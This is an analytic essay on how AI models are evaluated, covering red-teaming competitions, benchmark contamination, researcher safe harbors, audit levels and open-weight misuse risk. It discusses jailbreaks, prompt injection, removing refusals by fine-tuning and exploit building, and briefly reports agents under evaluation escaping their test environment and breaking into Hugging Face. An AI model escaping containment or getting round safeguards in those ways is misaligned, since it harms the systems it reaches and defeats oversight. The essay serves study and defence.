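Prizes influence what people look for. In 2025, Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 people, rewarding those who broke the most models, worked fastest or were first to cause a particular behaviour. Under its rules, the first 50 newcomers to succeed would each receive $100, and the ten best participants would get a faster route to a job interview at Gray Swan or the UK institute. Gray Swan also sensibly offered $10,000 for examples of models refusing harmless requests, because a model that refused everything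 would otherwise have come first.

No prize went to anyone who found a problem outside the listed behaviours. The 2024 event at DEF CON let participants choose any behaviour that conflicted with the model card, but it needed far more work from the judges.

Participants also select themselves, and tend to be people who enjoy breaking software and have the time to do it. A few of them affect the results disproportionately. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of the families each came entirely from one person. If one of those people had not taken part, some models might have looked safer.

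This matters less for security than for other purposes. A company defending an agent wants to know what the best attackers can do, and higher prizes may attract more of them. Gray Swan's *Latest News* from October 2026 announces another challenge, with $300,000 in prizes. But skilled hackers competing for money are very different from the general public, and their findings provide little evidence about whether a model treats a benefits claimant or a patient badly.

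Companies help pay for the competitions in which participants attack their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors in 2025. Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models anonymous in its results at the request of the companies that supplied them. One of these seven had the fifth-highest attack success rate, but customers can't tell from the results whether it is the model they use.

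Anthropic proposed the later competition, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper about it. Attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had some of the lowest success rates. This doesn't prove bias. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, software checked most of the harmful actions, and staff from British and American government institutes also co-wrote the paper. Still, companies helped design the scenarios, and a company's model may do better in situations its own staff have already thought about. Gray Swan also has an interest, because it sells protection for AI systems and benefits if customers believe models are easy to break.

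The companies' help allowed participants in 2025 to attack some models before their release, which outsiders could not have done alone. Organisers could keep this benefit and reduce the conflict of interest by inviting people without ties to the companies to write some of the scenarios, and by accepting only models whose names they may publish with the results.

### Failures in ordinary use

MonitrLLM (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source browser extension that lets people report what went wrong when they were using a chatbot normally, not trying to break it. After a conversation with ChatGPT, users fill in a short form about what they wanted and how it went, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and add a link to the conversation. Researchers can then read the conversation alongside the user's opinion of it.

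In a two-week trial, 26 students at an American university submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. About 40% of the conversations they analysed were requests for information or an explanation. Others were about writing, planning, programming or mathematics. The students were mostly happy, with an average rating of 4.19, but the researchers counted 45 conversations (23%) as failures. They counted a conversation as a failure only where the student's comments or rating suggested that it had not met its goal.

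Some of these failures would be hard to find any other way. One student gave a long conversation 4 out of 5 but added that about 10% of it was inaccurate. Another had asked for 25 reputable sources and found only four of them useful. An outsider reading the conversations might not have noticed these problems, and a hacker would have had no reason to look for them.

Students reported failures in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12% of those without. Ojewale and colleagues infer that long conversations often indicate difficulty rather than interest. That seems plausible, but hard tasks probably lead to both more prompts and more failures, so making conversations shorter wouldn't necessarily help anyone.

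The 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails, because the students chose which conversations to report and could only report mistakes they noticed. They all attended one university and entered a raffle for gift cards. The researchers wrote the form and chose the categories of failure themselves, although they think a tool's users should decide what it measures. For now, MonitrLLM is better described as a tool that a community could take over.

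A patients' group or a trade union could adapt the form and set up its own version without asking a developer to take part. It would still depend on OpenAI, because the tool reads conversations through ChatGPT's sharing links and would stop working if OpenAI removed them.

### When test questions become training data

People who enter a competition or report a conversation supply new material each time, whereas a benchmark reuses the same questions. Benchmark creators usually publish their questions so that others can check and repeat the test, but this makes contamination likely because model developers collect much of their training data from the web.

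SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from the public records of open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes tests the model can't see. But the original programmers' fixes and tests are all online, and model developers often train on this kind of material.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench benchmark, in 2024, after experts had removed problems that seemed unfair. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a detail, such as a function name, that the description never mentioned, so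 they rejected correct fixes. Others checked for features that were not part of the described task.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the original corrections would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a detail that came from a later version of the project and was missing from the problem's description.

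OpenAI then used a model to question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. For some problems, all three models could recall the original correction or specific parts of the description word for word. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores.

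This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score. The 59.4% also applies only to problems that a model had found difficult, so the rest of the benchmark may be in better condition. OpenAI competes with the other companies on this benchmark, so it has an interest in whether people keep using it. However, the research institute Epoch AI also rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

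OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reported that the best score on the benchmark's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But it also estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its advice. Reviewers using AI agents found faults in 27.4% of the problems, and a separate group of engineers found them in 34.1%. The problems came from the same kind of source as the earlier benchmark's, where programmers had written tests to check one particular change rather than to judge other people's solutions.

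The auditors needed the questions, the tests and the original fixes to find these faults. Publishing this material contaminated SWE-bench Verified, but it also let people discover that many of the problems were unfair.

### Hidden tests

Keeping the questions secret is one way to prevent contamination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute new datasets, which NIST keeps away from developers and uses to test leading models. Developers can volunteer their models to see how they compare with others. The first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST warns that the early results will not predict performance in every real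 application, because there are only a few datasets.

Secret questions also have to stay secret during the test. A tester who uses a closed model through its provider's service sends the questions to the provider's computers, so she has to trust the provider not to keep them or persuade it to let her run the model somewhere else. Keeping the questions secret is easier with an open-weight model, which she can run on a machine without an internet connection.

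The main drawback of a hidden benchmark is that outsiders can't check the questions. If it had as many faulty problems as SWE-bench Verified, the public would see only the scores, and a developer who complained about an unfair question could seem to be making excuses for a poor result. People who use the results have to trust NIST to find its own mistakes, much as they otherwise have to trust a company's internal testing. NIST doesn't sell models, so its conflict of interest is smaller, but assigning six engineers to each problem would be expensive for a public body too.

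A tester can reduce this drawback by publishing a few sample questions, letting independent experts inspect the rest in confidence, and releasing old questions after replacing them. Outsiders can then check whether the earlier scores were trustworthy without contaminating the current test. Replacing questions requires a steady supply of new ones, which competitions can provide. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their collection of attacks private and update it from later competitions.

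In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face (mentioned in PYMNTS's report on NIST's programme). Organisers who test capable agents therefore have to keep the questions secret and also isolate the environment from real systems, even if isolation makes the test less realistic.

### Unequal practice on public leaderboards

Developers can also gain an unfair advantage on a public test without seeing the questions, if the organisers let some of them practise more than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's public ranking. The study found that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the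 best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

This helps a company even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose it enters 27 copies of the same model, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of ten points. On average, the best copy will score about 20 points above the model's true score. A small developer who enters one version gets no such advantage. In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain may be real, but visitors to the website can't tell how much.

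Cohere's own models were on the leaderboard, so it was not a neutral critic, and the operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the study. Private testing is useful because it lets a developer find a fault before the public does. The operators could keep it and still treat developers more equally by giving each the same number of private entries. If they also published every version's score, readers could see how many tries it took to get the best one.

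## Independence: who may test a model, and on whose terms

Outsiders can do much of the work in a test without controlling it. In July 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined eight other institutes in testing AI agents. It wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test material into Kiswahili, marked answers and helped analyse the results. But Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the marking instructions and led the analysis. The published reports do not mention Kenya's institute running a model itself.

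*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish taking part in an evaluation from having authority over it. It calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators use their own judgment about methods and results, and publish what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. It adds the practical conditions that the evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and that their institution must be able to keep testing over time. For example, a university group that is free to publish its findings would not meet the last condition if it depended on free computing credits that expire in March.

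Participants in a public competition are not independent in this sense either, because the organisers choose the models, the forbidden behaviours and the scoring. A researcher who wants to make those choices herself needs permission to test the model and the means to do it.

### Terms of service and US law

Most people can test a closed model by opening an account, but they must first accept the provider's terms of service, a contract that requires them to follow a usage policy listing forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that the terms for popular systems prohibited much ordinary red teaming, such as jailbreaking a model. A developer could respond to a violation by closing the researcher's account or suing her.

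Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost access to their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't tell how common this was. They do describe the case of an artist who reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also banned their credit cards and e-mail addresses.

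Researchers often had no way to contest a suspension. Of the seven developers, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Two US laws add to the risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised, and companies have used it against security researchers. The closest example from generative AI that Longpre and colleagues give is a copyright case in which OpenAI argued that the New York Times had hacked its model to gather evidence.

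The rules may do the most harm by stopping research before it starts. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers study milder attacks than they otherwise would, or share sensitive findings only with people they know. These reports come from informal conversations among people who do this work. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, the conversations leave out anyone who was deterred altogether, so they can't show how much research the rules prevent.

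Open-weight models avoid part of the problem because researchers can download and attack them without risking an account. Longpre and colleagues found that outside research concentrated on OpenAI's models, which many people use, and on Meta's open-weight Llama models. But the licence for an open-weight model can also have conditions. Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to use the model if she used its outputs in litigation over intellectual property, although Meta could not delete her copy.

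### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts when they test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed both a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension, because a company can suspend a researcher's account without suing.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set aside any terms of service that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account suspended by mistake.

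One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards. Someone who stole users' data could call it research, but would lose the protection for breaking the rules. This is a good answer for lawsuits, since a court has time to examine the evidence. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a provider that sees someone asking for help with a weapon may need to act within minutes.

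They suggest that universities, non-profits or public bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The provider could then recognise approved researchers by their access keys. This would work for a professor, but the artist who tested Midjourney might have struggled to find a sponsor. As an alternative, they suggest an independently reviewed appeals process, which would be open to more people but would help only after a suspension had interrupted their work.

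In 2024, Meta and Anthropic promised some safe harbor protection for security research, but each reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers whose findings embarrass a company may not want to rely on its judgment. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, who still found the scope unclear.

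No company can promise immunity from prosecution. Some content, especially certain images, is illegal to produce even in a test, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

### What has changed since 2024

The US Copyright Office clarified how Section 1201 applies later in 2024, after researchers asked for an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Office's parent body, the Library of Congress, refused the exemption, partly because the law did not apply to common research methods. In the Office's view, researchers do not violate Section 1201 merely by using jailbreak prompts or prompt injections, opening a new account after a ban, or getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests.

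A researcher can cite this if a company threatens to sue her under Section 1201 for using one of these methods. But the methods may still break the company's terms of service, and she could face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking encryption also remains risky if the research has a purpose other than security.

The distinction between security and other research matters because most existing protections were written for people who look for security flaws. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But a researcher who finds that a model gives worse legal advice to women may not count as a security researcher. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in Johnson (2026), *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, that the department's policy does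 not necessarily apply to all AI research.

According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators in February 2025.

HackerOne runs programmes through which researchers report flaws to companies. In January 2026 it published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not sue, waive some of its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. HackerOne also says that an organisation should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. These provisions address the weakness in Meta's and Anthropic's older promises.

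The framework has three limits. First, it is voluntary. HackerOne's customers have to switch it on, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research applies to new programmes by default. Second, adopting it does not add any systems to the list that researchers may test. Third, it covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If a shop adopts it for a customer-service chatbot built on another company's model, the shop's promise not to sue testers does not bind the model's provider. Some developers' own policies have the same limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, covers its internet-facing systems but not those of its contractors.

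New state laws have not helped much. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states. Four of the bills are now law. The bills impose duties on large developers and create no new offences for researchers. But none contains a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an advanced model, such as when a specialist asks a model to sort the results of a scan she was hired to run.

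Someone testing the model itself has a different problem, though they may meet the same refusals. Disclose.io, which campaigns for safe harbors, argues that a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. It presents this as an inference and notes that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills. Connecticut's law may reduce the problem because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it, which excludes an authorised test.

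### Asking for permission

A cautious researcher can ask the developer before testing a model. For their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models. None replied, so the researchers left those models out. They had authorised access to one closed model family, but their main results come from five open-weight models whose licences permit such tests.

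Leaving out the closed models may have affected the findings. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment on the one closed model they could use, the main patterns were the same but attacks succeeded less often. They could not find out whether this was true of the other companies' models. The team included four people from Google, and a researcher without such connections probably has even less chance of getting a reply.

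Developers also run programmes for outside testers, but they choose who takes part. According to Johnson, OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants, chooses their projects, and may ask some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues add that applicants to researcher access programmes often never learn they were rejected, and that many researchers believe it helps to know someone at the company. A company may well find useful flaws this way, but outsiders do not decide what to look for.

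### The PAAI framework

Researchers who have permission to test a model still can't test it if they can't afford to run it. Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) to examine who controls everything a test depends on.

Power over testing has two parts. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. At its higher level, this means setting the rules. At a lower level, it means supplying questions that fit someone else's rules, as Kenya's institute did in 2025. Infrastructure authority is control over computers, data, funding and access to models.

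Access means the terms on which the evaluator gets these resources, including who is eligible, how long access lasts, whether the supplier can withdraw it and whether the evaluator may publish freely.

Adequacy means that the test is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place it is meant to describe. Even a carefully built test can be of little use in some places. For example, Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, partly because it neglected tropical diseases.

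An evaluator is independent if they can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval. Adan and colleagues record authorship separately, because being credited for contributing to a test does not enable anyone to repeat it.

They applied the framework to twelve African projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, selected from more than 200 sources. Three researchers classified each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The two kinds of power combine into four configurations.

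| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | African projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody if the project ran no models | 5 | Partial in three; limited to a critique or review in two |
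| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 | High in two; partial in one |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | 0 | Found only in the joint government tests |

Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and the SAfriSenti project in South Africa were rated high. Sunbird studied how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A charitable grant paid for the study's computing, about 20 hours on powerful chips. SAfriSenti labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages to test whether models could recognise the feelings expressed in them. It used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, and had no outside funding.

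Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, was less independent. African researchers designed it, but they used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' services. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team published independently, but either company could have ended the team's access to its models.

A lack of computing power was not always the main obstacle to independent testing. In one study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to test whether a model trained in Spain would work on their patients. The Spanish team did all the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card. The African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but the paper mentions no role for them in the design or analysis.

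Adan and colleagues conclude that projects that controlled only the design were at most partly independent. They admit that this is partly true by definition, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion. The cases are more useful for showing what the projects did not control, such as credits that a provider could withdraw or a platform that belonged to another institute.

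Some of the classifications are debatable. Adan and colleagues class Kenya's work on the agent test as extractive, although Kenya wrote ten of the tasks. They put a study of herbal remedies that had no African authors in the same category. They also treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource but free credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them during a project. That difference is real, but grants also end, and all twelve projects relied on temporary resources.

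Uhura needed a company's permission to test its closed product, but Sunbird and SAfriSenti did not, because Sunbird trained the models it tested and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones. High independence may therefore reflect a project's choice of model as much as the strength of its institution, which supports the case for open weights.

### Joint tests by governments

A lack of money alone could explain the problems in Africa. To check this, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government institutes, most of them from rich countries. The first was a pilot in November 2024, the second covered ten languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and the third was the test of agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded the information about ten institutes in the published reports.

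The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. The reports do not mention Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three. Canada is rich, so money does not fully explain the division of work.

Kenya's role in designing tests grew between the second exercise and the third. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent test without leading it, and Kenya's was the only one of the four that did not run models. The reports can't show why. Kenya may have lacked computers, or the institutes may have agreed to divide the work. The same is true of Canada. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that work missing from the record may still have happened, since a report may describe its leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Any contracts between the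 institutes might settle the question, but they are not public. The researchers also plan to conduct interviews, which would help.

Adan and colleagues also suggest that the scoring software worked worst for the languages of institutes with the least control. In the test of agents, judge models disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This fits the pattern, since India had no institute in the exercise. The February 2025 exercise fits less well, because disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests. An institute with control can evidently still have a poor judge model, though it may be able to replace it more easily.

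In the language tests, Singapore used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Their results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, a gap that Kenya's institute would have good reason to investigate. Because the weights are open, it could do so without access to either developer's service, but it would need enough computing power to run the models and would have to obtain or replace Singapore's scoring tools.

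Adan and colleagues want to share control more widely by having each institute in a joint test lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and run the models directly. They also want written terms that last several years and let participants publish separately and reuse the material. But institutes need common scoring rules to compare results between languages. A participant could apply the common rules first, then publish a second set of scores based on its own rules.

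### When access ends

An evaluator can have everything she needs for one study and be unable to repeat it a year later. None of the company and charity programmes that supported the African projects offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so researchers usually had to apply again. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of funding, credits and other support. The company programmes also did not disclose their rules on what researchers could publish.

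Dependence on a company can affect research even if the company never interferes. A researcher who will need the company's credits next year may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. This is hard to prove in any particular case, because nobody sees the study she decided not to do. Longer agreements with clear renewal rules would weaken the incentive to hold back, and support from a source with no stake in the result would weaken it more.

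Governments can end access too. In June 2026, a US export directive led to the suspension of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A safe harbor would not have protected a study of either model, because it is a company's promise and cannot override a government order. Even a researcher with her own copy of an open-weight model could face legal limits on using it.

### Broad access and deep access

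A developer can give many people limited access to its system or a few people much deeper access. Developers have reasonable grounds for restricting the deepest access. Brundage and colleagues note that showing outsiders a model's weights or internal records could lead to leaks, theft or sabotage of trade secrets, or even of assets important to national security. They suggest secure premises, monitored computers and agreements with penalties for disclosure.

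Similar precautions can hide the evaluator's questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software from the non-profit OpenMined that is meant to protect both sides' secrets, but so far only on small systems that the public does not use.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies whose models they test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had employee-level access at Anthropic as of October 2026. An embedded evaluator may be able to ask why a team released a model despite a worrying result, which nobody can learn by prompting the model. But she needs the company's consent to be there, and she may become reluctant to criticise people she sees every day. Her independence depends on whether she can choose her own questions and publish findings the company dislikes.

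The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues describe it, evaluators must at least be able to send the model their own questions, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the findings are presented. An evaluator whose contract lets the developer rewrite her conclusions would fail the last condition, however much access she had.

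None of the eight African projects the standard could apply to documented all of these conditions, but Adan and colleagues think few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also point out that the standard is for evaluators who already have access. A developer could satisfy it with one favoured evaluator and ignore everyone else who asks for access.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit of a company can justify. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system through its API. They can turn off its filters, but they mostly have to accept what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months checking internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests. The third involves white-box access and several years of continuous monitoring. The fourth is meant to detect deception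 even by a determined company, and could support a treaty between countries.

In January 2026, only the lowest level was ready for use, and the two highest were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, at least $1 million at the second, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

The table compares the four levels with cheaper and more informal arrangements.

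| Arrangement | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Bad answers from the public product, including in languages and fields the developer's staff don't know | Causes, unreleased versions and abilities hidden by safeguards |
| Downloaded weights | How an open-weight model behaves without filters, and sometimes why | Flaws specific to a closed model, and how the developer makes decisions |
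| Audit, level 1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests expose, and obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the company conceals |
| Audit, level 2 | Careless safety work, and selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| Audit, level 3 | Most concealment, and large training runs the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
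| Audit, level 4 | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and decisions that employees can see | Whatever the company keeps from those employees |

An auditor with more access to one system may still learn little about the company. A developer may have dozens of models, including early versions for partners and internal tools with more powers than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could examine the best-behaved model thoroughly and reach a true conclusion about it, while a riskier one runs unexamined elsewhere. A small change, such as giving the model a new tool, could also make the conclusion outdated within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor changes and withdraw a conclusion once it no longer applies.

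Deep access also raises the question of who pays the auditor. An auditor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such relationships at every level, and at the third level they want the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if companies adopt the proposal. That is a reason to have someone check the auditors, which the group also recommends.

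Giving a few auditors deep access cannot replace broad access, but the two can work together. If a Kenyan farmer told an auditor about a bad answer in Kiswahili, the auditor could search the company's records to see whether it knew about the error before release and ignored it.

The public also needs a way to check what auditors say. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may have to publish a shortened report and give the full version only to the company's leaders and, in some cases, regulators. Most readers then have to trust the auditor about anything left out. But if an auditor publicly reports that the model refuses a certain kind of request, a researcher with an ordinary account can check by sending such requests, provided that the company does not suspend her for doing so.

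## Misuse: what open weights and open tools add to an attacker's means

A provider can suspend a criminal's account as well as a researcher's, but it cannot cut off someone who has downloaded a model's weights. This is one of the main reasons people oppose publishing weights. Their argument has four premises: releases that help testers also help attackers, these releases add to what attackers already have, nobody can recall them, and the added harm exceeds the benefit. A premise can be true of weights but false of testing software or published attacks, so it helps to consider the three separately.

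### Removing the safeguards

A developer can publish a filter along with a model's weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial for users to disable. An attacker who disables the filter faces only the model's trained refusals.

Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed refusals cheaply by training a model a little further. Harmless training can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may inadvertently make it refuse less. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

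The safeguards on some recent open-weight models may do little to stop attackers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, helped British and American government testers with offensive tasks without refusing.

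Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything, so a small model that learned little chemistry will not become expert in it. Further training on a dangerous subject can make a model more capable, but Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that its original training limits the improvement.

Studying the weights can also reveal flaws that closed models share, and published training data can show attackers where the refusal training was thin.

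The first premise is therefore true of weights. But the public competitions showed that attackers often succeed against closed models without seeing the weights, so access to the weights may not enable much additional harm.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm people could do with open models beyond what they could already do without them. The table follows the paper's analysis of one threat, hackers using a model to find flaws in software.

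| Step | Analysis in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals, small groups or governments could use a model to find flaws to exploit |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders use such tools too, reward people who report flaws and protect systems in several layers |
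| 4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | Models can help defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't greatly change the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left some out. They say that these six studies, though not necessarily wrong, can't show on their own that open models increase the risk. For instance, an open model can give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but that information is also on the internet.

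The result also depends on what the analyst compares the open model with. The model might help an attacker much more than a search engine does, but only slightly more than a closed chatbot that anyone can use for $20 a month.

The conclusion about software flaws was reasonable in 2024, but evidence from 2026 casts doubt on its assumptions. When a software company publishes a security fix, the fix shows where the flaw was, and users who haven't installed it are still exposed. Turning the fix into an exploit, a working attack on the flaw, used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent fixes for the Firefox browser.

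In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar result with GLM-5.3, the open-weight successor to GLM-5.2. According to its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

This was a test by researchers, so it doesn't show that criminals are doing the same. Building an exploit for a known flaw is also a different threat from finding an unknown one, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against lumping such threats together. A new analysis would start from the fact that skilled attackers could already build such exploits. GLM-5.3 may let people who lack the skill do it cheaply, with no provider to notice them. Defenders could respond by delivering fixes faster or by not publishing them until users can install them.

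### A trial with 153 novices

Finding out what a model adds requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on tasks that modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

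Four of the people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without access (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete all three.

However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the actual success rates, with models to without, is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

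Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

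The trial can't settle the question for the models of 2026, which are more capable and which people may have learned to use better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. They tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of a model because she would notice its mistakes. But they also provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

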